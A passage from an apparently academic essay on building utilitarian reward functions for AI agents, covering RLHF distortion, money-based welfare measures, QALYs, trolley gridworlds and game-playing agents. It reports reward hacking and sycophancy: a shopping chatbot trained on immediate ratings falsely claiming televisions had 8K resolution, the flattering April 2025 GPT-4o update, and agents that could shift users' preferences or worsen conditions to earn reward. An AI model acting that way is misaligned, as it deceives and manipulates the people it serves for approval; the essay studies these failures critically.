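*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model gives. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. In a representative case, the distortion of this version grows roughly in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. Without a mismatch, it grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

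This refines the earlier result more than it refutes it. The earlier paper had left open the case without a mismatch, and Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers. The later paper's practical advice to developers is to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. In a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the researchers conclude that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF fail. That seems fair, but "decent" still allows users to lose a good part of the achievable utility, and the finding doesn't change the example of the 187 tenants.

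A good average can also hide a bad result for some people. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole, not the groups within it. They look for methods that give the same guarantee to several groups at once. A strict utilitarian would accept an uneven result if it had the highest total, but might still want a guarantee for each group in case one group's utility was measured wrongly.

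### Asking for more than one comparison

More information per person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify which types of preference exist in the population and how common they are. But the developer has to use the connection between each person's two answers. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't lower the limit for RLHF or Nash learning. Response times may also indicate how much people care.

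Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider what developers could do if they knew each person's preferences separately. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. Suppose the features are warmth and savings on bills, with weights of 3 and 1 for Ann and 1 and 2 for Ben. A heating policy that adds one unit of warmth and removes one unit of savings changes Ann's welfare by 3 − 1 = 2 and Ben's by 1 − 2 = −1. Total welfare rises by 1, so a utilitarian would adopt the policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that finding the best policy under this assumption is a fairly simple optimisation problem, and that a designer can add limits on how much anyone may lose.

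The designer still has to choose how much each person counts, because Harsanyi's theorem, cited to justify the weighted sum, doesn't supply the weights. Ben could also exaggerate by reporting weights of 10 and 20, so that the policy appears to leave him 10 points worse off and the designer rejects it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two ways to remove the incentive to exaggerate. One is to let people vote on each decision separately, which records only the direction of their preferences. The other is to follow the preferences of one person chosen at random. Both make honesty the best strategy, but neither compares how much Ann and Ben care, which the utilitarian sum requires. Economists often try to make exaggeration costly by expressing preferences in money.

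### When ratings rise and welfare falls

People often rate advice before finding out whether it was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from such ratings. They trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers, who were played by a larger model. One version learned from feedback given right after the conversation. The other learned from hindsight feedback, given after the shopper had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase.

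They then recruited 200 people to try the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored no purchase as 0 and an unsuitable product as −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

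| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In a sample conversation from a related model, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The claim pleased the customer until the television arrived. Simulated outcomes remove the reward for such claims because the outcomes depend on the product, not on what the chatbot promised.

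Hindsight feedback is a practical approximation of an informed preference. It corrects the kind of mistake Cal made about his radiator. Such mistakes were easy to correct in the experiment because the researchers had told participants what to want, and one fact determined whether they got it. Later ratings are less trustworthy when the outcome is an experience, as with the colonoscopy patients who remembered a longer procedure as milder.

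A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its model at the time, GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in small trials had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI had released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

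Training on approval may also do damage outside the tasks used in training. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on shopping, then gave them general tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training on immediate feedback raised the sycophancy score from 0.685 to 0.700, and training on hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667. Both changes are small but in the expected directions.

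### Changing what people want

An agent can also satisfy people's preferences by changing them. If the heating agent keeps every flat at 14 °C for years, some tenants may become like Eve and give it top ratings for very little heat. Their ratings would be sincere, and they wouldn't lower them in hindsight. Russell's essay argues that social media algorithms already do something similar. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the long run can learn to make users more predictable, instead of just finding what they like.

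Suppose Ann would rate an evening of reading 8 and an evening of short videos 3. After a month in which an app heavily promotes videos, she would rate reading 2 and videos 9. An agent rewarded for her satisfaction at the end of the month gets 9 if it changes her preferences in this way and 8 if it leaves them alone. By her original preferences, the video evening is worth only 3, so a designer might count only her original preferences.

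But the numbers could be exactly the same if we replaced the videos with playing the piano, and the promotion with lessons that Ann asked for. Counting only her original preferences would then penalise the lessons. Averaging her old and new preferences wouldn't help, because any formula that uses only these numbers will give the same result in both cases. The cases differ in how Ann's preferences changed, because she chose the lessons and understood what they were for.

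Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a designer needs an account of which changes in people's values are legitimate, but acknowledge that how to give one isn't obvious. A cautious designer could refuse to reward any extra satisfaction that comes from a change the person didn't ask for. To apply that rule, the agent would need a record of what Ann wanted before it started working for her.

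## Willingness to pay and other measures in money

A tenant is less likely to exaggerate how much she wants heat if she has to back her claims with her own money. This is one reason economists often measure the strength of a preference by how much money a person would trade to satisfy it. An agent could add up these amounts and use the total as its reward.

### Paying, accepting and compensating

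Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something. Willingness to accept is the least the person would take to go without it. Suppose Ann's utility from her income y is the natural logarithm of y, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount, and a warmer flat adds a further g. The most she would pay, p, leaves her exactly as well off as before:

ln(y − p) + g = ln(y), so p = y(1 − e^(−g))

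For small gains, p is close to g × y. The least she would accept instead of the warmer flat is y(e^g − 1), which is also close to g × y.

The gap between the two amounts grows when more is at stake. If Ann has an income of £20,000 and a winter without heating would cost her 0.5 units of utility, she would pay up to £7,900 to avoid it but would not agree to it for less than £13,000. Her income limits only the amount she can pay. To choose between the two amounts, a designer has to decide whether tenants already have a right to heat.

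The usual rule for adding such amounts is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in slightly different versions in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. If they did pay, nobody would lose, and the change would be an improvement by the Pareto principle. The test seems to let economists rank plans that help some people and hurt others without comparing one person's welfare with another's.

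But it does compare their welfare, because it adds up their money. Suppose the heating agent can warm only one of these flats:

| | Income | Gain in utility | Would pay about | Payment ÷ income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £20,000 | 0.01 | £200 | 0.01 |
| Ben | £200,000 | 0.005 | £1,000 | 0.005 |

Ann would gain twice as much as Ben, but he would pay five times as much. An agent that maximises total payments therefore warms Ben's flat. Adding the payments amounts to assuming that an extra pound is worth the same to everyone (unit comparability for money). But with logarithmic utility, an extra pound is worth 1/y, which is ten times as much to Ann as to Ben.

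### Weights for income

Dividing each payment by the payer's income recovers the original gains, and Ann's flat wins. Logarithmic utility is one case of a more general function:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is income or consumption, and η (eta) is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. An extra pound is worth c^(−η). If η is 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. As η approaches 1, the function becomes the logarithm.

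HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, sets η at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Before weighting benefits by income, analysts adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. They must present weighted and unweighted results together. The weights depend on the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book Supplementary Guidance: Discounting* sets this elasticity at 1.0 for discounting future benefits and lists published estimates of up to 1.5.

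| η | One pound to Ann counts as | Ann's £200 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 to Ben | £200 to Ben |
| 1.0 | £10 to Ben | £2,000 to Ben |
| 1.3 | £20 to Ben | £4,000 to Ben |
| 1.5 | £32 to Ben | £6,300 to Ben |

Ann gets the heat at any η above about 0.7, so the disagreement does not change the outcome here. But if Ben were willing to pay £3,000, he would get the heat with η at 1.0, and Ann would get it with η at 1.3.

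Income weights give an extra pound the same value for any two people with the same income, although it may do far more for someone with large medical bills. They are also applied as if the benefit stayed with the person who first receives it. A study in the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, Ann's landlord might raise her rent because her flat is now warm. The agent would then have applied Ann's weight to money that ended up with the landlord.

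The United States adopted income weights only briefly. Robinson, a Harvard researcher, recounts that the White House budget office (OMB) finalised new guidance on judging regulations in November 2023 and that the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, objected that the guidance had turned a test of efficiency into a tool for redistribution.

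### The value of a statistical life

Governments also use willingness to pay to put a price on deaths. They don't ask what someone would take to die, since most people would refuse any sum, but what people would pay for slightly less risk. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the EPA, 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000:

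value of a statistical life = payment / reduction in risk = $100 / 0.00001 = $10 million

Together they would pay $10 million and expect one fewer death. The figure isn't what anybody would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated, gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The rise reflects higher prices and real incomes. The central estimate at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is $14.1 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026).

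HHS also values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, which makes one statistical life worth about 696,000 hours. An agent whose reward used these values would accept one expected death to save 700,000 people an hour each. This trade sounds monstrous, although people accept small risks to save time when they drive instead of taking the train, which is safer.

People with more money pay more for safety. With logarithmic utility, Ben would pay at least ten times as much as Ann for the same reduction in risk, so his life would count for at least ten times as much as hers if lives were valued strictly by willingness to pay. Agencies avoid this by using one average figure for everybody instead of each person's own willingness to pay, so the 2023 guidance exempted risks of death from its income weights.

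Age has been more controversial than income. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew 2024 guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure. Its reasons included weak supporting evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulations.

### Health benefits without a price

The EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on some health benefits. Its analysis of a new rule for combustion turbines, published on January 12, 2026, put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said this was because its earlier analyses had often given the public false precision, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). It still estimated the cost to industry, at roughly $22.6 million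 a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*.

Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", Planet Detroit reported. The EPA replied that declining to put a price on a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it, according to The Republic. An official who reads the whole analysis may still consider that effect. But in a reward function, a benefit without a number adds nothing to the total, so the agent will give it up for any saving, however small.

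Uncertainty about a benefit justifies using a wide range of values, but zero is hardly a plausible value for preventing deaths. HM Treasury recommends asking how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to change the decision. At $14.1 million per statistical life, the turbine rule would be worth its cost if it prevented two deaths a year. Experts may be able to judge whether it would prevent that many even if they can't agree on an exact number.

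Benefit–cost analysis has lost influence more generally. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, write that since January 2025 the Trump administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of their costs and benefits.

### The AI Economist

In the projects so far, people calculated welfare from money and then made the decision themselves. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used such a calculation as the reward for a reinforcement learner that sets taxes. Its economy is a simulation in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each worker learns to maximise this utility:

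u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the worker has, L is the total labour so far, and η is 0.23. The tax planner sets the rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. After each step, the planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues defined in two ways. One is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to their coins. The other is equality times productivity, where equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when all workers have the same number, and productivity is the total number of coins.

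They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same taxes. In the full simulation, it did better than the formula:

| | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
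|---|---|---|
| Four workers | 8% | 12% |
| Ten workers | 2% | 8.6% |

The formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others, but in the simulation it does. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, and the poorest workers, who sell them, earn less. High earners also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets, but the planner still did better than the formula.

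*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of social welfare. In the experiments, a version of the US federal income tax always did worse than the Saez formula on weighted utility, but often did better on equality times productivity.

Zheng and colleagues call the weighted average utilitarian, but this is doubtful because income weights are supposed to convert money into utility, and these weights multiply numbers that are already utilities. The weights also change with the outcome, so a gain that hurts nobody can lower the score. Suppose one worker has 100 coins and another has 1,000, and ignore labour. Their utilities are 43.7 and 263.9, and the weighted average is 63.7. If the richer worker then finds 3,000 coins, that worker's utility rises to 769.8, but the weight on it falls from 1/11 to 1/41. The weighted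 average falls to 61.4, even though the sum of the utilities rises. A planner maximizing this average would therefore prefer that the worker not find the coins, which violates the Pareto principle.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built a later version in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played both the planner and 100 workers. They based the workers' skills and backgrounds on US census data. The planner again divided each worker's utility by that worker's income. In one setting, workers also lost utility whenever the model judged that the person it was playing would be dissatisfied with the taxes.

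In that setting, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the US federal rates, and taxes found by a grid search scored 114% higher. The planner did worse than the Saez-style benchmark in the paper's two main comparisons, although the abstract describes it as improving on Saez taxes. When Karten and colleagues let three workers elect the planner, two of them kept electing each other and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Like the distortion ratios for RLHF, these percentages depend on where zero is set on the utility scale.

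In both simulations, the planner could optimise welfare because the researchers, or the model, had supplied the workers' utilities. A planner in a real economy would see people's incomes but not their utilities, and it might assume the wrong utility function for some of them. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any actual economy.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems have used medical costs as a proxy for need. Many offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex illnesses, and use an algorithm to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The hospital they worked with automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for extra help, and asked doctors to consider others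 in the top 45%.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so the algorithm wasn't wrong about costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors.

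They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Predicted outcome | Share who were Black | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
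| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although none of the algorithms used race as an input. A better-known figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.

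The algorithm's maker confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. An experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The Green Book's income weights would not have been enough to fix this, because low incomes explained only part of the missing spending. Doctors didn't correct much of it either. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The designers had to measure illness itself, and the hospital already had the records to do so. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reports that an automated tool could identify the fairer target from the records of only 1,024 patients.

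### The case for money

Defenders of money as a measure say that it records how much people care, that it is available almost everywhere, and that governments can correct for inequality through taxes.

Bids can show how strongly people feel, which votes can't. In the earlier example of 1,000 tenants, 187 cared ten times as much about plan A as the other 813 cared about avoiding it, but the votes came out even. If everyone had the same income, the 187 might offer £10 each and the others £1, and plan A would win by £1,870 to £813. But when incomes differ, a high bid can come from a strong preference or a high income, and the agent can't tell which without knowing what the bidder earns. If it gives more weight to bids from poorer tenants, tenants have a reason to understate their income. A bid also depends on what the bidder believes, even if the belief is false, so Cal would still pay to keep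 his harmless radiator off.

An agent can also make people willing to pay more by making them worse off. Tenants will pay more to warm their flat from 10 °C to 20 °C than from 18 °C to 20 °C, so an agent rewarded for their payments could let the building get cold before offering to heat it. Measuring each tenant's gain against how warm the flat would have been without the agent would remove this incentive.

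Market prices don't always provide a good measure of welfare. Heat and housing have market prices, but monopolies, pollution and customers' mistakes can distort them. Other things have no price, so analysts estimate one from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for a house near a park, or from surveys. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, so surveys lack the protection against exaggeration that makes money attractive as a measure. HM Treasury advises analysts to use survey answers only when they lack good evidence from behaviour, because it considers the answers unreliable. It also accepts prices based on reported life satisfaction, but analysts derive these from a well-being scale and only then convert the result into money.

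The argument about taxes is the best of the three. Suppose the agent warms Ben's flat and Ben pays Ann £500 in compensation. Ann gains about 0.025 units of utility from the money and Ben still gains about 0.0025 after paying her. Their total gain is about 0.027, compared with 0.01 from warming Ann's flat. Maximising money and then sharing it can therefore produce more total utility than applying income weights to each decision. Like a tax, weights also give tenants less reason to earn, because they lose heat when they earn more.

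However, the argument only works if somebody makes the transfer. If Ben keeps the £500, total utility rises by only 0.005, half the gain from warming Ann's flat. The plan passes the Kaldor–Hicks test either way. Real tax systems don't track who lost heat on a particular night, and raising taxes to compensate people has drawbacks too, since the simulated workers responded by working less and moving their income around. Money also can't make up for some losses, such as death. A heating agent doesn't set taxes, so its designer should use income weights unless the building has a working scheme for paying the tenants who lose out.

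## Counting lives, casualties and life-years

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on death can have the agent count deaths or injuries instead. The simplest reward of this kind is:

R = −N

Here N is the number of people harmed. For the heating agent, N might be the number of tenants who are admitted to hospital with hypothermia. Admissions are easier to check than happiness, and a tenant can't inflate the count by writing 600 instead of 6.

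The formula treats every counted harm as the same loss of welfare. One night in hospital subtracts 1, and so does a death there. Lesser harms subtract nothing, so the agent would leave 39 tenants in the cold all winter to prevent one admission. The loss is also the same whoever is harmed, whether a child of five or a man of ninety.

A designer can relax these assumptions by giving each kind of harm its own weight, for example 100 for a death, 1 for an admission and 0.01 for a night of shivering. The weights are exchange rates between harms, and somebody has to justify them. But the simple count has exchange rates too, since it gives every harm a weight of either 1 or 0.

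### Lives, life-years and quality-adjusted life-years

Health economists have worked out the most detailed weights, using a unit called the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between.

Suppose a hospital's agent has one dose of a scarce drug. It can split the dose between two patients aged 80, or give all of it to Fay, who is 30 and uses a wheelchair, or to Gus, who is 40 and in full health. Any patient who doesn't get the drug will die.

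| | Lives saved | Years gained per person | Quality weight | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients aged 80 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Fay | 1 | 50 | 0.7 | 50 | 35 |
| Gus | 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that counts lives saves the two older patients, one that counts life-years saves Fay, and one that counts QALYs saves Gus.

Fay loses to Gus under the QALY count although she would live ten years longer. *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, which discusses Britain's National Health Service, calls this "double jeopardy" because a disability first lowers a person's quality of life and then lowers that person's priority for treatment. According to *The QALY is ableist*, defenders of the QALY reply that most people say they would give up some of their remaining lifetime for better health. If Fay would trade 50 years in a wheelchair for 35 in full health, the weight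 of 0.7 comes from her own preferences.

This reply compares two possible lives for Fay, but the agent has to choose between Fay and Gus. QALYs compare the two people by using the same 0 and 1 for everyone, much like range normalisation. If Fay enjoys her life in a wheelchair more than Gus enjoys his, the scale doesn't capture the difference. And if the weight of 0.7 comes from a survey of people who have never used a wheelchair, it may not even match Fay's preferences.

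Some critics want all life-years to count equally. A treatment that let Fay walk again without lengthening her life would then earn no reward. A designer could instead apply quality weights only to treatments that improve health, and not to those that save lives. Saving Fay would then earn 50, and curing her afterwards would earn another 0.3 × 50 = 15, while saving someone of her age who was already in full health would earn only 50. The agent would therefore prefer to save Fay, although both patients would end up with the same 50 healthy years.

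Whether double jeopardy is unfair depends partly on what equality means. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* contrasts utilitarians, who count each person's utility equally, with egalitarians, who want equal treatment for equal need. Fay and Gus have equal need, because both will die without the drug. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as disadvantaging a group out of proportion to the benefits for others. By that standard, passing over Fay to gain one QALY would be harder to defend than passing her over to gain twenty.

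A utilitarian can accept the unfairness if total welfare really is higher. The more serious utilitarian objection is that the weights measure health, and Fay's health may be a poor guide to her welfare.

*The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* treats the problem as more philosophical than practical, since evidence suggests that decision makers mostly don't use cost-effectiveness in a way that discriminates against disabled people. But an agent rewarded in QALYs would always choose Gus. The weights can also be negative, for health states that survey respondents rate as worse than being dead. The agent would lose reward for keeping a patient in such a state alive, even if the patient wanted to live.

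Counting life-years or QALYs favors the young, who usually have more years to lose. This reason differs from the argument that old people have already had a complete life. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old each have ten years left, a count of life-years treats them equally, while the complete-life argument favors the 30-year-old. *Healthcare Priorities* objects that some people reach old age without ever having had the goods that are supposed to make a life complete. It considers the reply that age is still a reliable enough indicator of whether someone has had those goods, and finds this more plausible for large-scale decisions, such as a government's, than for small-scale ones.

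### The trolley gridworlds

Engineers have mostly used the simpler count of people harmed. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway trolley heading for several people. Their agent moves around a small grid. If it is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley hits one bystander on a side track. Otherwise, the trolley hits the X people on the main track.

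The utilitarian reward is −1 for hitting the bystander and −X for hitting the others, where X is the number of other people. During training, the program drew X at random from 1 to 10, including fractional values such as 4.6. The environment doesn't specify how badly anyone is hurt.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Their second theory is deontological and counts only harm that the agent causes, so using the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's scores by the agent's credence (degree of belief) in it and add the results. If the agent has 50% credence in each, using the switch scores ½(−1) + ½(−1) = −1, and doing nothing scores ½(−X) + ½(0) = −X/2.

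They then tried a "boosted" deontology, with every number multiplied by ten. This describes exactly the same moral view, since it ranks the same actions in the same order and by the same proportions, but it changes the decision:

| Deontology's number for the switch | Combined score for the switch | Combined score for doing nothing | The agent uses the switch if |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −X/2 | X is above 2 |
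| −10 | −5.5 | −X/2 | X is above 11 |

Since X never exceeds 10, the agent with the boosted numbers would never use the switch at this credence. Ecoffet and Lehman say there is "no fact of the matter" about which scale is right.

One of their solutions, variance voting, applies variance normalisation to theories instead of people, so multiplying a theory's numbers by ten makes no difference. But as with people's scores, adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. They added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, which was never the best option under either theory. It increased the spread of the utilitarian numbers more than the spread of the deontological ones. This reduced utilitarianism's influence on the other choices, and the agent often stopped using the switch.

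The comparability problem here is how to compare moral theories. The −X in the count already sets how people compare, because it makes each person on the main track matter exactly as much as the bystander. Counting the bystander's injury as −10 (a "boosted bystander") would have changed the decision just as easily. Robbins would have called the choice between −1 and −10 for the bystander an ethical judgment too.

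The more recent *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 98 trolley problems in which minimising deaths is one moral norm among several. It ranks the norms and gives each one a much larger weight than all those below it. In the main example, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it towards three others or pushes one person in front of it. The score for minimising deaths is 1 minus one fifth of the number of deaths. If avoiding personal harm ranks above minimising deaths, their weights are 200 and 1, and diverting the trolley gets the highest overall score. If the ranking is reversed, pushing the person scores highest.

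This score is for evaluating agents. The default reward in the same environments adds 100 points for reaching a goal and subtracts 100 if the agent is harmed, but it has no term for the people on the tracks, so a designer has to add penalties for moral harms separately.

### The Ethical Decision Head

People who train an agent may not share the view of harm that a count is based on. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied this with 200 imaginary collisions in which a self-driving car can't brake in time and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. They followed a written set of rules to label the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians as the correct utilitarian choice.

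Their design includes a casualty penalty proportional to −N, where N is the number of pedestrians hit. This penalty is off by default, so the main experiment mostly used the count to check results. The agent's reward combined basic safety rules (30%) with a reward model (70%) trained on people's judgments about which of two outcomes was more ethical.

The agent trained on human feedback agreed with the casualty count in 42.5% of the test cases. When Mbrice and colleagues trained directly on a reward from the environment instead, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that people had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the agent had faithfully learned this preference.

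The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The "people" were two raters from a college population. With 40 test cases, 42.5% is 17 correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 58%. The 90.3% can't be a single score on the same cases, because each case changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

The agent's mistakes also look more like a training failure than a moral view. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the agent trained on feedback never chose it. A dislike of intervening could explain why the agent stayed on course too often, but not why it sometimes swerved right and never left.

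Self-sacrifice doesn't explain much either, because the labels leave out the car's passengers. An action that sacrifices them to spare pedestrians would therefore match the count.

Mbrice and colleagues argue that their training system worked because an agent trained on a second moral theory learned the right behaviour. But under that theory the right answer was always to stay on course, so the agent never had to tell one scenario from another. The success of direct training suggests that the problem lay in the feedback or the reward model. They could find out which by checking how often the two raters preferred the action with fewer casualties.

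If the raters did disagree with the count, either could be wrong by utilitarian standards. A rater who would let five pedestrians die because swerving feels worse than doing nothing is making a mistake. But it is also a mistake to leave out the passengers or treat a broken arm as equal to a death, and a rater who considered the passengers and the severity of injuries would lower the agent's accuracy.

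### Adding up players' points

In simple games, every outcome already comes with a number for each player, so a designer can add the numbers instead of counting casualties. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a "utilitarian" agent this reward for each round:

R = (agent's own points) + (other player's points)

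One of their games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Agent's points | Other player's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the other player defects | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Only the agent defects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A selfish agent always gains one point by defecting, but this takes two points from the other player and so lowers their combined score by one. After 10,000 rounds of learning, two utilitarian agents always cooperated with each other. A utilitarian agent also kept cooperating with a selfish agent that defected every time.

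Within a single round, the exploited agent maximizes its reward by cooperating, since a sum of 5 is better than 4. Over many rounds, this may reduce total welfare. If one round of retaliation persuaded the other player to cooperate, the sum would be 1 point lower in that round and 1 point higher in every later round. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore looks for strategies that achieve a high total but stop cooperating with players who don't cooperate. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that some types of moral agent can steer selfish ones towards cooperation.

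The results provide little evidence about whether adding the points mattered, because an agent rewarded simply for cooperating, with no information about anyone's points, achieved just as high a total in all three games that Tennant and colleagues tested.

A later experiment separated cooperating from maximizing the summed reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small language model, on a similar Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding it with the sum of both players' points, and it learned to cooperate. They then gave it a game in which each player gets 1 point if both cooperate, 4 if both defect, and nothing if their choices differ. Against an opponent who chooses at random, defecting produces an average sum of 4 points and cooperating produces 1, but the model nearly always cooperated.

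This resembles Yudkowsky's point about smiley faces. "Maximise the sum" and "always cooperate" both fit the training game perfectly, and the model learned the wrong one. A larger model, or training on games with different best choices, might avoid the mistake.

Outside games, there are usually no points to add. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had one language model choose the utilitarian action in 680 written dilemmas and trained a smaller model on its answers. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, the smaller model's utilitarian alignment score rose by 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how closely the model's choices match utilitarianism compared with two other moral theories. The reward depends on which action the first model labeled utilitarian and doesn't include a measure of anyone's welfare.

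Points in a game measure welfare only if the designer defines them that way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the other player gains 2. If each of the agent's points represented three times as much welfare as one of the other player's, cooperating would lower total welfare. The question of how to compare players' points rarely comes up because both players usually have the same possible scores, and in such games normalising the scores makes no difference. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) uses range normalisation, which matters when one player has more at stake.

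The sum also does not depend on how the points are divided. *Modeling Moral Choices* includes a separate agent rewarded for equality, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' points with a preference for fairness. Such agents may cooperate well, but their reward is not the utilitarian sum.

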